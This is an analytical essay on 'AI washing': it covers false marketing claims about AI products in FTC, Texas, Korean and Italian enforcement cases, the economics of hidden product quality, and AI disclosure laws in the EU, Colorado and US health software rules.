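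Later cases cover most kinds of false claim a seller can make about AI, including claims about performance. Evolv sold AI security scanners to schools and claimed that they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing, and set off alarms for harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. accessiBe claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet the accepted standards for users with disabilities, and paid $1 million.

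IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and lacked adequate evidence for the claim about bias. A claim about training data can therefore be deceptive in itself, even though the FTC did not charge Workado on that ground.

Air AI and Growth Cave made promises about income. Air AI sold business owners and would-be entrepreneurs access to software that was supposed to hold sales calls like a human employee, and it made earnings claims and refund guarantees that the FTC called false. Growth Cave sold courses and software with the promise that AI would do much of the work of running an online business. Customers could be ruined even if the software worked fairly well, because the lie was about how much money it would make.

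### Active Listening

In 2023, Cox Media Group, a large American broadcasting and marketing company, began offering small businesses a service called Active Listening. The service was supposed to pick up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, use AI to find people talking about a leaking roof, for example, and add them to a list for a local roofer's advertisements. The website said, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI," and salespeople asked customers, "Where do you want us to listen?"

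According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Cox, the service did not listen to anyone or use any voice data. Cox bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and the people on them lived all over the country. Cox coached its staff to tell customers who doubted the service that its sources of voice data included Amazon, Google and Samsung.

Cox also assured customers that the people being overheard had "opted in" by accepting their devices' terms of service. The FTC replied that clicking through mandatory terms is not consent to surveillance inside the home, and that the service itself would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

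Cox had bought Active Listening from MindSift, a small firm that worked with another, 1010 Digital Works. MindSift let Cox sell the service under Cox's own name. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the two suppliers $25,000 each. The total of $930,000 is to go to Cox's customers. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that the FTC issued the final orders, which run for 20 years, on August 26, 2026 and announced them the next day.

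The FTC did not allege that Cox knew the service was fake. It did not need to, since a claim can be deceptive under consumer law whatever the seller believed. The FTC therefore has less to prove than shareholders do, who mostly have to show intent or recklessness. The rule also gives a company that resells someone else's AI a strong reason to find out what it is selling.

### Liability for supplying the tools of deception

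The FTC also charged MindSift, but not Cox, with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a legal theory that covers companies that equip others to mislead the public. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that MindSift wrote marketing language for Cox and ghost-wrote replies to sceptical customers.

The FTC had set limits on this theory eight months earlier, when it cancelled one of the Operation AI Comply settlements. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the commission's majority accused it of supplying a tool for fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. Commissioners Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the White House's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that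 Rytr had not broken the law.

The order lists three situations in which supplying a tool can create liability: the supplier wrote the deceptive marketing material itself; the product is inherently deceptive, with no honest use; or the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive. None of these applied to Rytr. It wrote no false advertisements, and a real hotel guest could use its software to draft an honest review. The original complaint cited some users who had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any fraud.

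Ferguson argued in dissent that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. The comparison is somewhat overstated, since a pencil cannot quickly generate large numbers of plausible hotel reviews. But the cases against MindSift and Rytr can still be distinguished, because MindSift itself lied, while Rytr sold a tool that others might have used to lie. By the same reasoning, the Norwegian students bear no blame for Workado's advertisements, because they published accurate results for a model they built for academic text. A developer that gave its resellers an inflated accuracy figure to print in their brochures would be in MindSift's position.

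The reversal does not weaken the law on AI washing, because Rytr's software did what its maker advertised. The FTC added that it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay. The episode does reveal a weakness of relying on broad laws. The outcome changed between 2024 and 2025 because the FTC's majority changed, although the facts about Rytr were the same.

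### Counting the cases

Fleischaker counts "more than a dozen" FTC cases associated with AI washing in 2025. Law firms' totals differ, mainly because they count different things. The Cox affair was one scheme that led to three complaints. Operation AI Comply is five cases if one counts everything the FTC announced, four without Rytr, and perhaps only one if one also excludes the business opportunity schemes as really being about income. Some lists include only complaints and others add final orders, so a case like Workado's can appear twice. A large total is therefore weak evidence that the FTC is examining ordinary AI products closely.

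Many of the recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, as Fleischaker also notes. This is probably partly because businesses buy much of the AI on sale. The ban on deception protects business buyers as well as households, and the FTC has long treated small firms as consumers in need of protection. A roofer is no better able than a homeowner to find out whether an advertising service really listens to televisions. Large companies can demand a trial or write an accuracy guarantee into the contract, and can sue if the product fails, but someone paying $49 a month for a text detector is not going to hire a lawyer.

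### Why the FTC recovers so little money

Workado paid nothing partly because the FTC has limited power to take money from a company that deceives customers for the first time. The agency normally can't fine such a company. Until 2021, the FTC often asked federal courts to order companies to repay what they had taken. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the provision the agency had been using, section 13(b) of the FTC Act, authorises injunctions but not repayment.

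The FTC still has two main routes to refunds. If the company has broken a specific FTC rule, such as the rules on telemarketing or business opportunities, the agency can sue for refunds and often penalties. This helps explain why so many of the AI cases involve schemes that promise an income. If the company has broken only the general ban on deception, the FTC must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A careless claim about accuracy might well not meet that standard. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, as Cox did.

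Once an order is final, each violation can cost a company up to $53,088, so the serious penalty is for the second offence. By the same reasoning about deterrence that applies to the SEC's fines, and apart from legal bills and embarrassment, a company that expects to pay nothing the first time has little financial reason to test its claims before it advertises.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

State attorneys general face fewer of these limits. Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Bracewell and Syed (2026) explain in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that, under the attorney general's interpretation, a statement can violate the act even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed. That would let the state compare anything a company has published with what the company does.

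In September 2024 Texas used the act against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

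Like the invoice reader's accuracy figure, the error rate means little unless we know what Pieces was counting. If each summary contains 20 statements about the patient, one severe error per 100,000 statements is 20 times as many errors as one per 100,000 summaries. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe, and someone has to decide whether a wrong admission date belongs in the same category as a wrong dose.

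Such a low rate is also hard to establish. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, assuming errors occur independently. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

Under the settlement, if Pieces uses a metric to advertise its generative AI, it must explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor assess the product's performance. Even if it advertises no figures, Pieces must also give its hospital customers documentation on matters such as the kind of data and models behind the product, its intended use and its known limitations. An attorney general thus used an ordinary consumer law to obtain from one company much of what supporters of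 the disclosure position want from every company.

Pieces disputes the state's account, and no court decided who was right. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It complained that Paxton's press release mentioned safety when the agreement did not. It also pointed out that it had spent years developing its own system for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries because no industry-wide system existed. That is a fair defence against the charge of inventing a convenient measure, but it is also the best argument for making the company explain the measure.

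The agreement carried no penalty, according to the National Law Review. It lasts five years, but the attorney general can rescind it after one year at the company's request. It binds only Pieces, so a competitor selling similar summaries to another hospital may keep quoting a rate it has never defined until someone investigates.

### Advertising self-regulation

In the United States, the advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews national advertisements, often after a competitor complains. Its decisions have no legal force, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers read them. Fleischaker lists the problems the NAD keeps finding in AI advertising: features advertised before they are available, demonstrations that make a product look better than it is, and productivity claims based on users' impressions.

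In 2025, the NAD recommended that Apple stop or change its "Available Now" claim for a set of AI features, some of which had not yet been released. That year it also objected to Microsoft's productivity claims for its Copilot assistant, because the study behind them asked users whether they felt more productive instead of measuring what they produced. These faults are subtler than Cox's. A competitor has the expertise to spot them and a commercial reason to complain, and the FTC's staff cannot always match either.

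### Cases in South Korea and Italy

In 2025, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission and the Korea Consumer Agency searched large online shopping sites for AI washing without waiting for complaints. They found 20 suspected cases, mostly household appliances. In nearly all of them, the seller had applied the term "AI" to simple automation, such as an air conditioner that adjusts itself using a temperature sensor. The sellers corrected or removed the listings. The authorities were thus willing to treat the label alone as misleading when the technology was too simple to justify it. American cases have mostly concerned more specific promises, so they rarely address whether the label itself is misleading.

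In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. It closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, including in Italian. European consumer law forbids traders to leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, so a seller there takes a bigger risk by saying nothing. However, Italian users gained only a more prominent notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, which is equally true of its competitors.

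### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's largest AI investigation so far may test how far the general ban can reach. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to one person familiar with the investigation, whose account is relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The same person said the agency asked about security incidents and safeguards and requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

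The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised about safety with what they did. That would be an ordinary deception case, though an unusually large one. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes an earlier demand for all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about the capabilities and accuracy of its products. Neither demand is a finding that anyone broke the law, but both show that when a regulator chooses to ask, existing law already lets it see far more of how a system works than any customer can.

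### What customers still don't learn

Investigations usually come too late for people who have already bought the product. Cox pitched Active Listening from 2023 until mid-2024, and the order that secured refunds became final more than two years later. Workado advertised its 98% claim from about November 2022 to June 2024. A customer who paid for the detector for the full year it was sold by subscription spent nearly $600, and the order entitled that customer only to an email.

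The email illustrates the other gap. The FTC dictated its wording, which tells customers that Workado claimed 98% accuracy and that, according to the FTC, the company had no proof. It does not mention the 74.5% or the 53.2%, or that the model was trained on research abstracts. Workado may keep selling the detector without publishing any accuracy figure, and a competitor that never advertised one may do the same. In most of the United States, sellers have nothing to substantiate if they make no claim about how well their AI works and leave no false impression.

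## The case for requiring companies to disclose how a system works

Supporters of mandatory disclosure are mainly concerned with sellers who say nothing about how their products work. They argue that sellers have this information, that buyers cannot see it for themselves, that it affects the risks buyers take on, and that sellers with something to hide will not volunteer it. If all four claims are true, buyers will learn how a product works only if the law requires sellers to tell them.

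Sellers usually know how their systems work. A company that employs typists, for example, has them on its payroll. The exceptions are mostly resellers, such as Presto while it relied on Hi Auto. A disclosure requirement would still do some good in those cases because the reseller would have to ask its supplier.

Buyers see only the output, and a correctly typed total looks the same whether software or a person produced it. They also can't easily tell whose model they are using. Many companies rent a language model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that these customers choose and pay based on advertised specifications, such as the model's size. A provider can bill for a large model and secretly run a different one, and the customer can't inspect the provider's systems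 to check. Specialists can sometimes detect a switch because each model has distinctive patterns of phrasing. But *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of AI models, cites research showing that developers can train one model to imitate another's output. Substitutions are therefore difficult even for specialists to detect, and an ordinary business has little chance of spotting one.

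### How hidden quality shrinks a market

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad cars, is the classic account of what happens when only sellers know the quality of their goods.

Suppose an automated invoice service is worth $100 to a buyer and costs the seller $75 to provide. A service that staff secretly run is worth only $40, because it is slower and strangers read the bills, and it costs $30 to provide. Both kinds are worth selling. But buyers can't tell them apart, and the market is split evenly between them, so buyers who know the odds will pay no more than the average value, 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $40 = $70. The honest sellers would lose $5 on every sale, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only staffed services remain, the price falls to $40.

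The remaining buyers get roughly what they pay for, but nobody sells the automated service any more, so $25 of value is lost for each one that would have sold. Akerlof counts this loss as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with whatever the cheated buyers lose.

In Akerlof's example, trade stops. The quality of used cars varies evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers as to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody pays 1. A lower price drives away the better cars, so the average car left is still worth less to buyers than the price, and no price works.

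Credible disclosure can keep honest sellers of invoice services in the market. Suppose a seller spends $75 to provide the service and can prove for $10 that software does the work. It can then charge $100 and keep $15. It can stay in business as long as the proof costs less than $25. But the proof has to be credible, because a seller that uses typists could tick a box on a form claiming the same thing.

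The result also depends on how common staffed services are. If q is the share of services that are automated, buyers will pay 100q + 40(1 − q), which covers the honest sellers' $75 cost as long as q is at least 7/12, or about 58%. At 80%, the price is $88 and every service sells. Disclosure would then add a cost and, at first, only move money between buyers and sellers. But honest sellers would make $13 a sale and dishonest ones $58, so more dishonest sellers would enter until the honest ones began to leave. The lemons argument for disclosure is therefore strongest where concealment is common or spreading, but nobody has a reliable count of how many "automated" services secretly depend on staff.

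Akerlof's paper discusses guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies, but it doesn't propose a duty to describe how goods work. An honest invoice company could promise a refund for every error and say nothing about its software. The refund would work well for accuracy, but it can't undo a leak of confidential bills, and a startup that has run out of money can't pay it.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies the lemons model to AI in a simulated market where people choose among good and bad systems with varying amounts of information. It argues that even a simple badge marking systems as low-accuracy can reduce harmful adoption if it reliably identifies the bad ones. Because the badge reports a measured result, the lemons argument supports informing buyers but doesn't settle whether they should be told how a system works or how it scored on a test.

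### Whether honest sellers would disclose anyway

One objection is that an honest seller will provide a $10 proof without any law if it raises the seller's price from $40 to $100. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in separate papers in 1981 and concluded that competition for wary buyers can force almost all sellers to disclose.

Suppose five invoice services have software that does 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the work, and buyers would pay $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 for them if they knew this. If none of the sellers disclose, buyers pay the average, $60. The best seller does better by disclosing and charging $100. The remaining four are now worth $50 on average, so the $80 seller discloses too. That lowers the average to $40, and the $60 seller discloses. The average is then $30, so the $40 seller also discloses. Buyers can now infer that the one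 seller that hasn't disclosed is the $20 seller.

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace has a low lifetime cost. A wary customer would wonder what the salesman's other charts looked like.

The chain breaks if proof is expensive. If proof costs $15 per service, the top three sellers still gain by disclosing, but the $40 seller would spend $15 to raise its price by $10, so it stays silent along with the worst seller. The chain also weakens if buyers think a seller may not know the answer, since a reseller could be silent because it doesn't know. The most important assumption is that buyers treat silence as bad news.

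Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption in the laboratory. In their game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

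In the example of the five services, a buyer with no suspicion would keep paying $60 for any service that disclosed nothing. The two worst sellers would then do better by staying silent, and their customers would overpay by $20 and $40. Real buyers are presumably somewhere between this and the perfectly suspicious buyers of the theory, but the worst sellers can profit from silence without lying.

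An important limit on this finding is that receivers made the mistake without repeated feedback. Buyers who keep discovering what companies left out may learn to distrust silence. An invoice company's customers get feedback on accuracy, because suppliers complain when a payment is wrong, but the customers may never find out who typed the figures. The laboratory result is therefore a more persuasive argument for requiring disclosure of hidden staff than of error rates. It is also more persuasive for a shop that buys one invoice service every few years than for a venture capital fund, which sees hundreds of pitches and can refuse to invest until it gets an answer.

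Policymakers could also help buyers who are too trusting without making disclosure mandatory. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that they should help customers understand what a company's silence can mean. A regulator could, for example, publish a few standard questions about AI services and list the companies that declined to answer them.

### How each layer of the mechanism affects risk

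This argument assumes that buyers are right to value the staffed service less. If typists and software were equally good for the buyer in every way, neither would be a lemon. Supporters of disclosure therefore need to show that the mechanism affects risk, and whether it does depends on the layer and the buyer.

Hidden staff create two risks that a customer wouldn't find by checking the output. The first is to privacy, since a law firm that uploads its bills may be showing a contractor's employees which cases it is working on. The second is delay. Suppose 30 of every 100 invoices need a typist, each takes three minutes, and ten typists are on duty, so they can finish 200 an hour. If customers upload 2,000 invoices an hour at the end of the month, 600 of them need a typist and the queue grows by 400 an hour. After five hours, 2,000 invoices are waiting, which is another ten hours' work. A customer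 who tried the service in a quiet week would have noticed nothing wrong. But a museum that wants its old printed catalogues transcribed, with nothing confidential in them and no deadline, can check a sample of the pages and gains nothing from knowing that people do the typing.

When a company hides its supplier, buyers don't know that they depend on that supplier too. Suppose a hospital pays for two transcription services so that one can cover for the other, and each is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both will be down together about 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. But if both rent the same model and every failure starts with the supplier, they will always fail together, for about 88 hours a year. The second service would then provide no backup, and testing each service separately wouldn't reveal this. Knowing the supplier's name would help the hospital much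 more than it would help a buyer who wants only one service and is choosing among competitors that all rent from the same company.

A system's technique affects how much work it takes to find its mistakes. Suppose two services each get 97 invoices in 100 right. One runs on fixed rules and leaves the other three blank, and a bookkeeper can fix those in six minutes, at two minutes each. The other uses a language model that fills in three plausible but wrong amounts. To find those, the bookkeeper has to check all 100 invoices, which takes 50 minutes at half a minute each. But the technique would make little difference to a company that already compares every invoice with its purchase order, because that check would catch both kinds of mistake. A buyer could also get the same warning, without being told the technique, from a test that counted blanks and wrong amounts separately.

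The Workado case shows how disclosing training data can help buyers. If Workado had disclosed that it trained its detector on research abstracts, customers checking marketing copy would have had good reason to doubt its 98% accuracy figure. This information matters less to a buyer that has tried a service on a large sample of its own documents, because the buyer already knows how well the service works on them. It becomes useful again when the documents change, such as when a British company starts buying from Polish suppliers.

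A company's objective matters only where its AI system has some discretion. For example, an undisclosed commission could distort the system's advice about which bills to pay first, but it is unlikely to affect how the system reads the total on a bill.

Buyers need specific facts, such as the share of documents that people read, and different buyers need different facts. A law has to set one list for all companies, so some will report facts that none of their customers need.

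### The Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency on investors' behalf, adopted a recommendation on AI disclosure on December 4, 2025. The vote was 14 to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The committee asked the SEC to require issuers to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how, if at all, their boards oversee its use, and report its material effects on internal operations separately from its effects on customers.

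The fullest account of the proposal by the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee is Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company could write its own definition of AI or use an official one, such as that in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It would disclose AI's internal effects, including job cuts, retraining and cybersecurity risks. For effects on customers, the committee suggested that airlines explain how AI influences their prices. Companies would disclose all this under the headings they already use in their reports, after a transition of up to a year.

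The committee's main reason was that investors couldn't compare companies. Existing disclosures were "uneven and inconsistent" (quoted in Sherman and Lewin, 2025, *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*). The committee blamed this partly on the lack of an agreed definition of AI and partly on uncertainty about what was material, which led some companies to say too much and others too little. A panel had also told members in March 2025 that guidance would help issuers "know whether they are using AI in the first place".

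Crowell & Moring also relays figures the committee cited, in which only 40% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about AI and 15% disclosed board oversight, while 60% viewed AI as a material risk. If these figures describe the same companies at the same time, at least 100 of the 500 saw a material risk and didn't disclose it. That would be a serious failure, but mostly one of following or enforcing the existing rules. The figures may come from different counts, though, since companies usually state their view of a risk in the same filings where they make these disclosures.

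Shibolet's *Client Update* reports that the two members who voted against the recommendation objected that it would add procedural burdens and that the SEC was trying to reduce disclosure duties. One of them said the recommendations were "headed in the exact opposite direction as the Commission" (The D&O Diary, citing Law360). *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (Ervine, 2025) reports that John Gulliver, a committee member, also worried about adding requirements while the SEC was streamlining them. The burden is a fair concern. The SEC's current direction is a good reason to expect the recommendation to fail, but it doesn't affect whether investors would learn anything from the disclosures.

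The SEC's commissioners, who have no vote on the committee, raised more substantial objections. Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, asked why disclosures should be uniform when companies use AI so differently. She also warned that a question about board oversight could lead companies to set up pointless oversight just to have something to report. The blog freewritings.law similarly argued that probably no company would admit it had decided it didn't need such oversight. Uyeda (2025), in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, approved of building on existing rules but doubted that companies could separate the effects of AI from the rest of their business. For example, an invoice company whose costs fell after it bought new software, moved offices and lost two managers would have to guess how much of the saving came from AI.

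Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation "very helpful" in the SEC's *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). But Atkins rejected new requirements at the same meeting, and the committee can only advise.

The D&O Diary thought the recommendation did not go far enough, and should have covered the risks of using AI as well as its effects, along with other companies' use of AI. It cited a lawsuit by Reddit's shareholders, who allege that the company played down the harm it suffered from Google's use of AI. An issuer could fully describe its own systems and still leave out the AI that most threatened its business, if another company ran it.

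The recommendation would also require companies to disclose little about how their systems work. Presto could have complied by defining AI as software that recognises speech, stating that its board received regular updates, and reporting that its product reduced restaurants' labour costs. It would have had to disclose the overseas workers only if it judged them material, and existing rules already required that. Legislatures that want such facts disclosed have had to name them in statutes.

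## What recent laws require to be disclosed, and to whom

Laws that require companies to disclose how their AI works give some people far more detail than others. European regulators will be able to see almost everything. Businesses that use an AI system will get a shorter account, and people assessed with the system may learn little more than that a company used AI. Most of these laws apply only to systems that help make important decisions about people, or only to certain kinds of model, so they don't cover much of what companies advertise as AI.

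### The technical file for European regulators

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the longest list of required disclosures. Its strictest rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring or policing, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device.

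Under Article 11, the provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) must write a technical file before putting the system on the market. Annex IV requires the file to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices, and what it is meant to optimise. The provider must also explain where the training data came from, how it chose and labelled that data, and which ready-made models or tools it took from other companies. A company that had tuned a high-risk system to steer people toward loans would have to state that in the file.

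The file also includes test results and the measures of accuracy behind them. Annex IV has no entry specifically for people who secretly do the system's work. It requires a description of human oversight, but in the act that means people who supervise a working system and can override it. Still, a provider whose contractors typed in the answers could hardly describe its system honestly without mentioning them.

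The provider must keep the file for ten years and hand it over when a national authority requests it. The authority has to protect trade secrets, so customers and competitors don't normally see the file. Providers of most Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, so a regulator might not read the file until something has gone wrong. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies the limit is whichever is lower. Giving an authority false information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

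Companies do not have to produce these files yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It took effect on July 27, according to Cooley, six days before the first deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for products.

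The delay happened partly because technical standards were late. If a provider follows an official standard, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the act. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, then by August 2025, and missed both deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. A provider preparing its file today therefore has no official standard for, say, measuring accuracy.

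### What businesses learn about the systems they use

A bank or employer that uses a high-risk system will get a separate document. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, limits and accuracy, including the metric used. A provider that claimed 99% accuracy would have to explain what that figure measured. The instructions must also describe known conditions that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs on particular groups of people and the data used to train it.

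The instructions that Article 13 requires for deployers contain less about how the system works than the regulators' file does. The provider need not name the company whose model it rents or state what the system optimises. Deployers do get a measured result, which is closer to what supporters of the testing position want, although the provider usually runs the test itself. Article 13 applies from the same postponed dates as Article 11 and carries the same fines.

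Colorado replaced its original AI Act with a law that has fewer requirements before the original took effect. The original, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and deployers to assess each system's impact. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, only weeks before the old law's start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops those two duties and concentrates on disclosure, record keeping and the right to challenge a decision.

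The new act covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or public services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Developers must give each deployer a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring it. They must also report updates likely to change the system's output in a way that matters for its intended use, which could include a switch from one rented model to another.

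Colorado's act does not require developers to disclose an accuracy figure, so a deployer could receive everything the act requires and still not know how often the system is wrong. Developers can also withhold trade secrets, as long as they tell the deployer that they have withheld something. A company that makes a component, such as a general language model, has no duties under the act if it doesn't know that someone has built the component into a covered system.

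The act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the act. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If a company can fix a violation, it normally gets 60 days to do so before the state may sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Each violation is a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 under Colorado's consumer protection law.

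The legislature gave the department of law only $46,190 to carry out the act in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, assuming the work would require 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. The department must also write rules under the act by January 1. It will probably depend on complaints to find violations, and a deployer can't easily complain about a limitation the developer never mentioned.

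### The American health software rule

American hospitals already receive more information about predictive tools than Colorado's act would give them, but they are about to lose it. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required certified health record software to show its users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offers, such as an alert for sepsis. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built the tool and who paid for it, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. A hospital committee could compare the data behind a sepsis alert with its own patients before switching the alert on.

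Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software. The usual sanction is loss of certification, which is a much more serious threat than most of the fines in other American disclosure laws because the developer could lose most of its hospital customers.

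The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has issued a final rule that abolishes the attributes. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria as well as the "model card" requirements, as people in the field call these lists. The final rule ends the model card requirements but removes only 14 criteria. It was published on October 28, 2026, and its main effective date is December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report on the rule by GAO, the congressional watchdog. As of early December, developers therefore still have to provide the attributes for about three more weeks.

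ONC said it removed the model card requirement because clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, complying discouraged investment, and other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic notes that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the savings from the whole rule, which do not show how much the model cards alone cost.

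After December 28, a hospital that wants these facts will have to negotiate for them in its contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the seller offers.

### What people learn when AI deals with them or judges them

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers more everyday products than the high-risk rules do. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that publish deepfakes must label them. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for violations.

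These duties began on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave providers more time to mark the output of systems already on the market. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the delay did not extend to the other transparency duties. The extra time ended on December 2, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), so Article 50 now applies in full to both old and new systems.

Article 50 protects people who might mistake a machine for a person, whereas AI washing often leads people to mistake human work for a machine's. If Presto had sold its drive-through system in Europe under this rule, it would have had to make sure customers knew they were talking to an AI. It would not have had to disclose that workers abroad entered every order. This accurate notice would have made Presto's exaggeration more believable.

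South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires a similar notice about more products. Companies must tell users in advance if a product or service relies on generative AI, or on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. They must also label generated content. Companies offering high-impact AI have to be able to explain, as far as technically possible, the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data. The science ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to give the advance notice. But it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

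The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a company makes by automated means alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Under Articles 13 to 15, the company must tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Data protection authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

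In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the credit agency had used and how. Providing a formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be, for example that the same person would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

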